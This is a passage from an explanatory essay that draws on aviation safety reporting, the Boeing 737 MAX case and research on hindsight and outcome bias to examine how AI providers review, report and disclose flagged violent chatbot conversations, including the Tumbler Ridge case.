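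Smaller schemes have the same difficulty. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects voluntary reports from small operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the season, better training or safer flying might explain the fall, but so might a loss of interest in reporting.

Voluntary reports are much better at revealing that a hazard exists than at showing how often it occurs. One report of an early descent at Dulles would have been enough to justify a warning, even if nobody could tell whether such descents happened once a year or once a week. To measure frequency, an investigator needs records that don't depend on anyone choosing to report, such as flight data. For an AI provider, the equivalent would be its logs of every flag, including the ones its reviewers dismissed.

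### Europe makes some reports compulsory

If an event may pose a significant risk to safety, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires certain people to report it within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. They include captains, controllers, mechanics, some ground staff, and people who design or manufacture aircraft. They normally report to their employer, which then has up to 72 hours to inform the national authority or the European Union's aviation safety agency. People can report other events through a voluntary scheme.

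This duty falls on individuals as well as companies, unlike the duty in the American AI laws. Under a rule like the European one, the engineer in the invented hospital case would have had to report the April near miss herself, and her company would have had to pass the report on. Her manager could still have kept selling the product, but someone outside the company would have known about the near miss before the patient died.

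Punishing people for mistakes they are required to report would be harsh, so the regulation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". It also requires employers to adopt just culture rules. It defines just culture as one in which people are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but which does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. These rules should protect a mechanic who misreads a badly written manual and fits the wrong bolt, but not one who signs for an inspection he never made. Someone who deliberately hides an event they had to report also loses protection.

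National criminal law can override this protection, and injured passengers can still sue. Five years after the regulation entered into force, a European Commission review found that it had brought in more and better reports, but that people had difficulty applying just culture. Some difficulty is probably unavoidable, because employers and staff can agree that gross negligence deserves punishment and still disagree about whether a particular mistake was grossly negligent.

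People who analyse reports may fear prosecution, because a report they put aside can look like an obvious warning after a crash. The regulation's preamble therefore also includes a request that governments not take action against officials whose decisions were reasonable given what they knew at the time. The request covers staff at public authorities but not analysts at airlines, whose position is much like that of someone reviewing a flagged chatbot conversation.

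### When people have died

After a fatal crash, the country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can also take part, as can the operator's country. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for these investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex.

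Under Annex 13, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and prosecutors who want to do so should run separate proceedings. Investigators normally send out a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within a year if they can.

The investigators should also be independent of the regulator, because the regulator's mistakes may have contributed to the crash. Congress passed a law separating the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, about a month after TWA 514 crashed. The board could therefore criticise the FAA in its report the following November without the department having a say.

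Annex 13 protects certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and private medical information. A country should not release them for purposes other than accident investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The rule is meant to encourage people to talk to investigators, because a pilot who expects a prosecutor to read her interview may say very little.

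US law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB interprets this as covering the board's own report, which contains its analysis and finding of probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. A widow suing an airline could show the jury the aircraft's altitude from a factual report, but she couldn't use the board's opinion that the captain should have known better and would need her own expert on that point. Most US courts give a company's internal review no comparable protection.

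None of this stops the public from learning in detail what happened. The NTSB's report on TWA 514, for example, quotes the crew's conversation up to the last seconds and criticises the captain, the controllers' procedures, the chart and the regulator.

| Scheme | What it covers | Is it compulsory? | Whose identity does it conceal? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Near misses and hazards, but not accidents or crimes | No | Reporters, people they mention and companies | Selected reports without names |
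| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Events that endanger people or could do so | Yes, for listed staff and significant risks | Reporters and people they mention | Mainly totals and trends |
| Accident investigation | Accidents and serious incidents | Yes; investigators can demand evidence | Often individuals, but not the airline or manufacturer | A detailed report on the accident |

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

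The warning in the 1974 case came from pilots, but with the Boeing 737 MAX it was the manufacturer's employees who had the warning, and aviation's reporting schemes did much less to reveal it. A MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. A cockpit alert was meant to appear if the two sensors disagreed by more than ten degrees. The alert was standard equipment, but it did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft because the software enabled it only on those with an optional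 display, which most airlines hadn't bought.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, traces who knew about the inoperative alert. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and told its software supplier. In September it decided to postpone the repair until 2020 and combine it with the introduction of another model. Boeing staff drafted a notice to the airlines but never sent it. A year later, Boeing produced a manual for Lion Air that described the alert as if it worked.

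Boeing did not tell the FAA, airlines or pilots about the problem with the alert until after the Lion Air crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*. Its public statement about the alert is dated May 5, 2019, eight weeks after the second crash. However, a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do some of its work had agreed to the delay in 2017, so in a sense the FAA's own representative knew before the agency did.

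Boeing's account has a similar ambiguity. The company said its senior leaders learned about the alert only after the Lion Air crash, but also that systems engineers, pilots and operations specialists had reviewed the matter in 2017. Both statements can be true, but anyone who heard only the first would misjudge what the company knew.

Boeing argued that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe, and neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. But Indonesian investigators cited its absence as a factor in the Lion Air crash, according to The Daily Herald's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*. A working alert could have pointed the crew of the aircraft's previous flight, and then the mechanics, to the faulty sensor. The FAA later told the committee that its safety rules had not required the alert, but that once the alert was part of the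 approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

The other well-known warning came from Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. On March 30, 2016, he emailed the FAA that the pilots' manual could omit references to MCAS because it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA eventually agreed. A few hours before his email, Boeing managers had approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. The committee found no evidence showing whether anyone had told him about the redesign.

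Forkner apparently found out that November, when he wrote to a colleague after a simulator session that MCAS was operating at low speed and that he had therefore unknowingly lied to the regulators. Boeing gave these messages to federal prosecutors in February 2019, shortly before the second crash. The FAA did not receive them until October, and the airlines and the public learned of them the next day. The head of the FAA demanded an explanation for the delay. Boeing later said that Forkner had been describing a simulator that wasn't working properly. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

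Whatever Forkner meant, a safety regulator should not have received messages about its own approval of an aircraft eight months after prosecutors did. Lawyers responding to a criminal investigation focus on what prosecutors have requested, and may not consider who else could use the information to prevent a crash.

Getting the rest of the information took considerable pressure. Over 18 months the committee sent 12 letters requesting records and interviewed about two dozen people, and whistleblowers approached it on their own. It received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, while federal guidelines were based on a four-second response. Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee as concluding that Boeing's lack of any duty to share this result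 "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement".

NASA's reporting system was open to Boeing's engineers, but it depends mostly on airline crews, who could hardly report a fault in software that their manuals did not mention. A reporting duty like Europe's might have worked better because it covers designers and manufacturers, but it applies only to events that may pose a significant risk. An engineer who shared Boeing's view of the alert could have decided in good faith that there was nothing to report.

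### What would carry over to AI

Protection for people who report near misses would carry over to AI fairly well. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company dismisses a flagged message because she thinks the user is joking. He later tells the chatbot that he meant it, but a friend talked him out of it. Nobody has been hurt, but if the reviewer tells her manager, she may get a bad appraisal, and outsiders will probably hear nothing. With something like NASA's system, she could report her mistake to a trusted third party, which would remove her name and warn other companies about conversations that reviewers tend to misread.

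Aviation offers much less support for a company that wants to keep its records secret after a death. NASA's system excludes accidents, and accident investigators publish what they find about the airline and the manufacturer. Annex 13 protects witness statements and cockpit recordings that investigators already have, so a company that refuses to hand over its records can't claim the same protection. Most of what is known about Boeing's handling of the MAX became public because investigators, prosecutors and legislators could see internal documents.

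The small number of AI providers would make it harder to conceal who had made a report. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands by deleting a few names. Only a handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, and OpenAI has described its review team as small. If a report mentioned a reviewer who wanted to call the police and a manager who refused, colleagues might recognise the reviewer at once. To protect her identity, the third party might have to wait several months and combine her report with similar ones. But having so few companies to call would make it easy to get an urgent warning to everyone who needed it.

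Airlines also have more in common technically than AI providers do. United and TWA crews flew to the same runway, used the same kind of chart and heard the same words from controllers, so a TWA pilot would have understood United's notice unchanged. AI providers write their own rules and train their own classifiers, so a flag may be a weak hint at one company and mean that a person is already worried at another. Some lessons would still apply across companies, such as how banned users return or how safeguards weaken in long conversations. To share the rest, providers would first have to agree on common terms, as aviation authorities have done for their databases.

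Competition makes companies in both aviation and AI reluctant to share safety information. NASA warns that a company running its own reporting scheme may suppress information that would put it at a disadvantage. The temptation may be stronger in AI, where providers advertise their safety and regard their detection methods as valuable secrets. This is a good reason for an outside body to receive the reports and remove the companies' names.

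Privacy is a bigger obstacle. A pilot's report is mostly about her own work and hardly mentions the passengers. A near miss at an AI company may involve weeks of a user's private conversations, and the details that make the case instructive can also identify him. Removing the reviewer's name doesn't protect the user, who hasn't agreed to have his case shared so other companies can learn from it. Reports about faults in the system mostly avoid this problem.

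The greatest difference between aviation and AI is that some AI users intend to cause harm. Both crews at Dulles wanted to land safely, and a better chart would have helped them. A person planning an attack could learn how to avoid detection from a published account of a missed signal, so outsiders should get less detail about some cases than pilots get about a bad chart. An AI scheme would also need a different rule on crimes. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached. Under that rule, a reviewer who admitted missing a criminal threat could lose her anonymity because of what the user did. The scheme would need a way to refer the user to the police while still protecting the reviewer.

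In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him about two weeks before the crash, and that no doctor had told the airline or the aviation authorities. They recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality to protect the public. This case is much closer to Tumbler Ridge than TWA 514 is, because a professional had a warning about one person, privacy was a serious reason not to pass it on, and the threshold for doing so was unclear. Despite the privacy concerns, the investigators published their findings about the warning within a year of the crash.

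NASA destroys the original reports, which is why pilots trust its system. Copying this practice for AI would need particular care, because a near miss in April may become evidence after a death in June. A provider should therefore have to keep its own logs and case notes even when an employee has reported the same event in confidence. Otherwise investigators might not be able to find out who had received a warning.

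## How does hindsight distort the judgement of missed warnings?

Even an investigator who has every log and case note reads them knowing that harm followed. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge makes an event seem more likely (hindsight bias) and how much it lowers people's opinion of a decision (outcome bias). Either bias can lead people to condemn a reasonable decision, but a company can also defend a poor decision by claiming that its critics are judging in hindsight.

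### Knowing who won the war

The founding experiments on hindsight come from a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four endings was. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as the true one, with a different ending for each group, so three groups received false information.

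Students who did not know the outcome of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who read a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the uninformed group. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had been told that an outcome occurred rated it as more likely than uninformed students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

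The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. According to the description, British officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses". One group of uninformed students rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a British victory rated it at 5.78. Similarly, someone reading a chat log could easily focus on the violent messages if they know about a shooting, or on the questions about plot if they know that the user finished a crime novel.

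Fischhoff acknowledged that people can learn something from an outcome. A Gurkha victory, for example, would be some evidence that the Gurkhas had been stronger than they looked. He therefore asked a second group of students, who had read an ending, to answer as if they had not. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points. A third group guessed what students who did not know the ending had answered, and the reported ending gained 8.7 points. The third group's task is closest to what a minister or a reporter does when asking what OpenAI's reviewers should have seen in June 2025.

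### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff's work owed a good deal to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on why the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the United States. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he credits her with analysing how hindsight led people to blame the navy's commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that were "buried in noise". Wohlstetter used "signal" to mean information that points towards the coming event, and "noise" to mean the irrelevant or misleading information around it. Fischhoff quotes her observation that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

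For an AI provider, most of the noise is other users' thrillers, jokes, angry venting and questions about the news. After an attack, an investigator searches for one name and finds one file, but the reviewer had seen that file in a queue with many others. Publishing the Tumbler Ridge attacker's complete logs would show readers the alarming passages among her other messages, but not the other cases the reviewers were handling that week.

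### The same decision with a different ending

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a bad result lowers people's opinion of a decision even when they know the odds. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

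The students knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so the death gave them no new reason to criticise him. Of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards, seven said that results should not affect the rating. Four said they had ignored the results, yet all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

Another experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision-maker of overlooking a symptom. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. People might judge police referrals the same way, so that a reviewer's call seems perceptive if officers find a stockpile of guns but outrageous if they find a frightened novelist.

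Knowing the outcome also sways experts. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Some anaesthetists may have inferred from a permanent injury that their colleague had made a mistake the summary left out, which would be a more sensible reason for the shift than bias.

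In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford students considered whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case trapped ice and debris caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood. Others heard almost the same evidence at a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery, with instructions to consider only what the city could have known. In the planning group, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57% of those in the trial groups held the city liable for not hiring one.

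That gap does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may also underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, which they call a foresight bias. A reviewer who has read a thousand alarming conversations that, as far as she knows, led to no harm could easily become too relaxed about the next one. People who judge her decision afterwards might then correct some of her error while adding their own.

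A bad result can also be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey note that if a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, the result provides some evidence about it, and that this matters most when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. As long as OpenAI does not disclose its reasons for the Tumbler Ridge decision, people can reasonably draw some inference from the shooting.

### How well does the research hold up?

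Hindsight bias is widespread but usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 65% of people who know the result will give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a similar effect, a correlation of 0.17 (roughly 0.35 standard deviations), and called it small.

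Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions than for case histories and real events, and larger effects in studies that included neutral outcomes than in those with good or bad ones. These averages do not suggest that a massacre produces much more hindsight bias than a quiz.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication database of the open-science group FORRT, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two later attempts failed. The larger, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12.

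Outcome bias has held up better in replication. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The effects were large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. Outcome bias may be the more serious problem when judging a provider, since a critic could accept that an attack was very unlikely and still think much worse of the staff because it happened.

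Two small studies concern violence in particular. In one, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), British doctors discussed a patient's case and learned the outcome halfway through. Those who learned that the patient had killed someone began to stress passages about danger to others that they had given less attention before. The results are preliminary and cover only ten doctors, but they fit Fischhoff's finding about relevance.

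Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, had 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals rate an offender's risk of reoffending. They found significant hindsight bias only in the novices. This is mildly encouraging for anyone planning to have specialists judge such cases, but with 49 professionals divided among three conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias in them.

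### 80,000 flags and 72 attackers

People also often confuse the chance that an attacker had been flagged with the chance that a flagged user will attack. An invented example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and 80 of them will carry out an attack in the coming year. The provider's software flags 90% of the future attackers and only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It therefore flags 72 future attackers and about 80,000 other users. The chance that a flagged user is a future attacker is 72 divided by 80,072, or roughly 0.09%.

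The flag is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance that a user is an attacker from one in ten million to about one in 1,100. But a reporter who investigates an attack starts with the attacker and looks for a flag, and has a 90% chance of finding one. The headline "Company had flagged killer" would be true after nine attacks in ten, though nearly all the flagged users were harmless. If the provider improved its software to flag 99% of attackers, the headline would be true more often.

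Human review changes the odds a great deal. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation and judge three-quarters of the attackers and 1% of the others dangerous. Investigators then study those cases more closely and recommend a police referral for two-thirds of the attackers among them and 5% of the others.

| Stage (invented figures) | Future attackers | Other users | Chance that a user at this stage will attack |
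|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 80 | About 800 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 72 | About 80,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Judged dangerous by a reviewer | 54 | 800 | About 1 in 16 |
| Recommended for referral | 36 | 40 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

The last two rows depend heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly judged 10% of the harmless users dangerous instead of 1%, the chance at that stage would be about one in 150. Reviewers also read much of the same text that triggered the classifier, so a story that fools the classifier may fool them too.

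Even a low probability of harm can justify acting. The city in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment needed a 10% chance of a flood to justify paying for an operator, because a flood cost only ten times as much as the operator. A shooting is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit that a far smaller chance could justify the visit. One in 16 would surely be enough for most people. At one in 1,100, the police would visit 80,000 harmless people and frighten or hurt some of them, so the case for having a person read the conversation first is much stronger.

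Nobody outside the companies can fill in this table with real figures. OpenAI has not published how many cases reach each stage of its review, and its total of over 200 police referrals in a quarter covers only the last stage. OpenAI can publish such counts, since its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but the page gives no figure for violence flags.

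### Was the June 2025 decision reasonable?

The low base rate is OpenAI's best defence, because in June 2025 the reviewers could not have known that this user would be one of the rare attackers. Their critics now know her name and what she did, and may have read passages from her second account. A fair judge would have to set aside everything she wrote after the decision and everything the police learned later.

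But this defence weakens at each stage of review. If the account had been one of 80,000 unread flags, hardly anyone could blame the company for missing it. By the time OpenAI banned the user, its staff had read her messages and reportedly debated calling the police. The relevant base rate, which only OpenAI could estimate, is how often people whose cases get that far go on to attack. It may be thousands of times higher than the rate for ordinary users.

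Employees who urged a report at the time would be the best evidence against the company, because they did not know about the shooting either. If OpenAI's investigators did recommend a referral, as the plaintiffs allege, then at least some trained people with the same file saw the danger beforehand. Their recommendation would not prove that those who disagreed were unreasonable, since sensible people can disagree about a close case. How often the investigators made such recommendations would also matter, because a manager who received thousands of them might reasonably have stopped treating each one as urgent.

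The date of the evidence matters too. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. An employee who now sincerely recalls having been sure about the Tumbler Ridge user may have forgotten the doubts they had at the time. A message from June 2025 would show what that person thought then.

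Staff criticism made after the Tumbler Ridge shooting has less weight on this point. AI Law Wiki (2026) summarises a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about the company's failures to report violent plans. The employees may well have been right, and they may have been drawing on older cases, but by then everyone at the company knew about the shooting.

On the public evidence, it would be unfair to say that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, but we can still ask why a case serious enough for a ban and a debate did not justify a phone call, because the answer depends on what the staff knew at the time. If their messages show that investigators recommended a referral and that someone overruled them without answering their reasons, people could criticise the decision without relying on hindsight. If the messages show that the staff carefully applied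 a strict rule, the criticism should go to whoever wrote the rule. Fischhoff calls it "both unfair and self-defeating" to punish people for errors in a fallible system without admitting its faults and improving it.

### What "we would refer it today" proves

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account "with the benefit of our continued learnings", so in the company's view the account met the newer criteria. Those criteria can be met even if a user never discusses all three of an attack's target, means and timing, which suggests that at least one was missing from the June conversations.

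Baron and Hershey accept that people can properly use an outcome to revise their estimates for similar future cases. A company should learn from a shooting, and doing so is not an admission that its original decision was wrong.

The statement is also weak evidence of what a reviewer would do today. The people who applied the new criteria to the June account knew that its owner had killed eight people. Fischhoff's students could not set aside an outcome that meant nothing to them, so OpenAI's staff may have found it hard to set aside this one. A reviewer who read the same conversations among 50 others, without knowing about the killings, might still close the case.

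Finally, the statement leaves out how many more harmless people would be reported after the change. In the invented example, a provider that refers only the cases its investigators recommend reports 76 people, 36 of them future attackers. If it loosened the threshold and referred everyone whom a reviewer judged dangerous, it would report 854 people, 54 of them attackers. That is 18 more attackers and 760 more harmless people. Many would accept that trade-off, but nobody can judge OpenAI's real trade-off from the one account that everybody now knows should have been reported.

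### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Warning people about hindsight is the easiest remedy and probably the least useful. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a stronger warning on some of their trial students. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who got no such advice. Weber and colleagues did find that raising awareness helped their novices, but one small exploratory study is weak evidence against the other findings.

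Asking people to list reasons for the opposite result has better support. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier experiments in which stating why other outcomes might have occurred, or listing facts that favoured them, reduced hindsight bias without removing it. Their own students were only told to think about alternatives, which may be why the advice failed. An inquiry could therefore require each member to write down, before reaching a view, the best reasons there were in June 2025 to believe that the user would never hurt anyone. This may not help much, because Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, show less of it.

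The order of the questions may matter as well. In the experiments reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the same events both with and without hindsight. Two weeks later, all of them tried again to judge as if they did not know the result. Those who had originally made the hindsight judgement last gave the true outcome a 63% chance on average, against 54% for those who had made the foresight judgement last. An inquiry could use this by having its members finish by considering how things looked in June 2025.

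The Nixon study is good evidence that memory shifts towards what happened, so a note made on the day is a more reliable record of a reviewer's judgement than her testimony a year later. A useful note would give her estimate of the danger, the reasons on both sides and what would change her mind. If reviewers recorded their estimates as numbers, the provider could also compare them with outcomes across many cases. About 2% of the users given a one in 50 chance of violence should turn out to be violent, and if 10% did, the staff underestimated the danger.

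A good note removes the fair excuse for relying on the result, because the judge no longer has to guess what the reviewer knew. It does not protect the reviewer from outcome bias, though. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information and still rated the doctor lower when the outcome was bad.

The most promising remedy is to have people judge the case without knowing how it ended. An independent body could take the June 2025 file, remove the names and later events, and mix it with files on other users whom OpenAI flagged that spring. Experienced reviewers would then decide which they would refer. People cannot be swayed by a result they do not know, and every experiment that compares informed people with uninformed ones relies on this. But none of the experiments above tested this as a way of reviewing real incidents. Caplan's anaesthetists, for example, did not know the study's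 purpose, but they did know how badly each patient had fared.

Courts have trouble doing anything similar. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a 1989 proposal to split trials so that jurors would judge the decision before learning the outcome. The two writers who proposed it were concerned about psychiatrists sued for releasing patients who later became violent. Jurors would still guess that something terrible had happened, because the case had gone to trial. A mixed set of cases avoids this problem because the reviewers can know that some ended badly without knowing which.

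If half the files belonged to attackers, the reviewers would soon learn to suspect everyone, which OpenAI's staff had no reason to do. It would be better to hide one attacker's file among 100 similar ones and see where the reviewers ranked it for danger. If most of them put it in the top three, the company would struggle to argue that the danger could not have been seen, but critics would have to reconsider if it came 60th. Tumbler Ridge may now be too famous for this test, since many reviewers would recognise the conversations, but the method could work for less publicised cases.

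Publishing how many similar flags were not followed by harm would supply the figures missing from the table. Without them, even an unbiased person cannot work out how well a flag predicted harm. There is less reason to think that the figures alone would make people judge more fairly. Baron and Hershey told their students that the operation killed 8% of patients, and the students still blamed the doctor when a patient died. These experiments don't show that a newspaper reader would be fairer if given a count of harmless flags.

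A provider also can't easily establish that a warning led to nothing. After banning a user and hearing no more, it may not know whether he calmed down, moved to another chatbot or hurt someone in a way that never reached the news. If a police visit prevents an attack, the case may look like a false alarm in the statistics. Providers should therefore count cases with unknown outcomes separately from those in which somebody checked and found no harm.

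## What harm can disclosure do?

Disclosure can expose the private conversations of people who have hurt nobody. For example, to test whether OpenAI's reviewers could have seen the danger in June 2025, independent experts might try to pick one attacker's file out of 100 similar ones, and they would read 99 other people's conversations in the process. Critics also expect disclosure to cause copycat attacks and needless police visits, and to lead companies to stop looking for danger. The companies fear lawsuits. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others, and several depend on who receives the information or how the law sets the penalties.

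### The secrets in a chat log

A user may tell a chatbot about his affair, his sister's abortion or a colleague's drinking. The sister and the colleague never agreed to be in the record, and if the user has died, he can't correct it or agree to its release. One view is that the provider should therefore keep the conversations confidential.

A coroner can read a transcript in private and use only the passages that bear on the death, so disclosure need not mean publication. She can also protect people from each other. Suppose a 19-year-old dies by suicide and his stepfather asks the provider for the logs, which describe years of abuse by the stepfather. Sending them straight to the family would be a bad mistake, which a coroner could prevent by reading them first.

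The dead have few privacy rights. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover them, though member states may make their own rules. British data protection law covers only the living. Canada's federal privacy law for companies lets them disclose a person's information without consent 20 years after the person's death, which implies some protection until then. Companies can still obey a court order at any time. In British Columbia, the right to sue for a violation of privacy ends when the person dies, and most American states have a similar rule. But relatives can have a privacy interest of their own, and the US Supreme Court relied on that interest in 2004 when it let the government withhold photographs of a dead official.

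The sister and the colleague have a stronger claim because they are alive. Germany's highest civil court considered the interests of people in a similar position in 2018, after Facebook refused to let the parents of a 15-year-old girl read her messages to find out whether she had killed herself. Facebook refused partly to protect the people who had written to her. The court sided with the parents, who had inherited her contract with Facebook. It reasoned that anyone who sends a message takes the risk that someone besides the recipient will read it. That reasoning does not apply to the sister, because she wrote nothing.

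People can still be identified after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chat logs contain far more detail than searches. Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 residents, many of whom could probably recognise a neighbour from a sentence or two.

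The public can learn much about a provider's conduct without reading any conversations. The date of a flag, the job title of the person who read it and the referral threshold describe the company's work, and publishing them would reveal little about the user's sister.

### Copycats and witnesses

Another objection is that vulnerable people imitate what they read about. A chat log describes a person's last months more intimately than a news story does, so publishing it could lead to more deaths.

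Research on suicide supports part of this argument. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun, Pirkis and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of earlier studies. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, and when the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. The paper found no clear effect for general reporting on suicide, and it found signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results. Most people whose chat logs reach a court are not celebrities, but a lawsuit can bring worldwide attention to a teenager's death.

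The evidence on mass shootings is more divided. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers et al., 2015) estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States raised the chance of another for about 13 days and led to roughly 0.3 further incidents. The estimate is based on how the dates of the killings clustered. *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox et al., 2021) also measured news coverage and found that it had little short-term effect on the number of shootings. Neither result rules out slower imitation by someone who studies an earlier attacker for years.

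Redaction works well for the most dangerous details. The California judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge conversations let the parties remove guidance on making weapons, and a publisher can also remove suicide methods and ways of avoiding detection. Redaction is less effective at keeping attackers from becoming famous, because an attacker's account of her grievances may attract admirers even if it contains no practical information. An investigator can avoid this by summarizing the conversations in a few neutral sentences, with dates and the number of times the chatbot refused. Readers then have to trust the summary, so someone independent should have access to the full text.

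Publication can also harm a police investigation. Witnesses may mistake what they have read for their own memories, and an accomplice may learn which messages to delete. These are good reasons to delay publication while a suspect is at large or awaiting trial, but they are much weaker when the attacker acted alone and is dead. They don't justify withholding records from the police, who can tell a provider when secrecy is no longer needed.

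### Will companies call the police too often?

A company that fails to report an attacker will face headlines and lawsuits, but it will probably hear nothing more if it reports a harmless user, such as a novelist. If the law or the public blames providers for every attacker they didn't report, they have good reason to report almost every flagged user to the police. Few flagged users are dangerous, so most of the people the police visited would be innocent.

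Such mistakes can seriously harm the person involved. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, as *The New York Times* reported in 2022.

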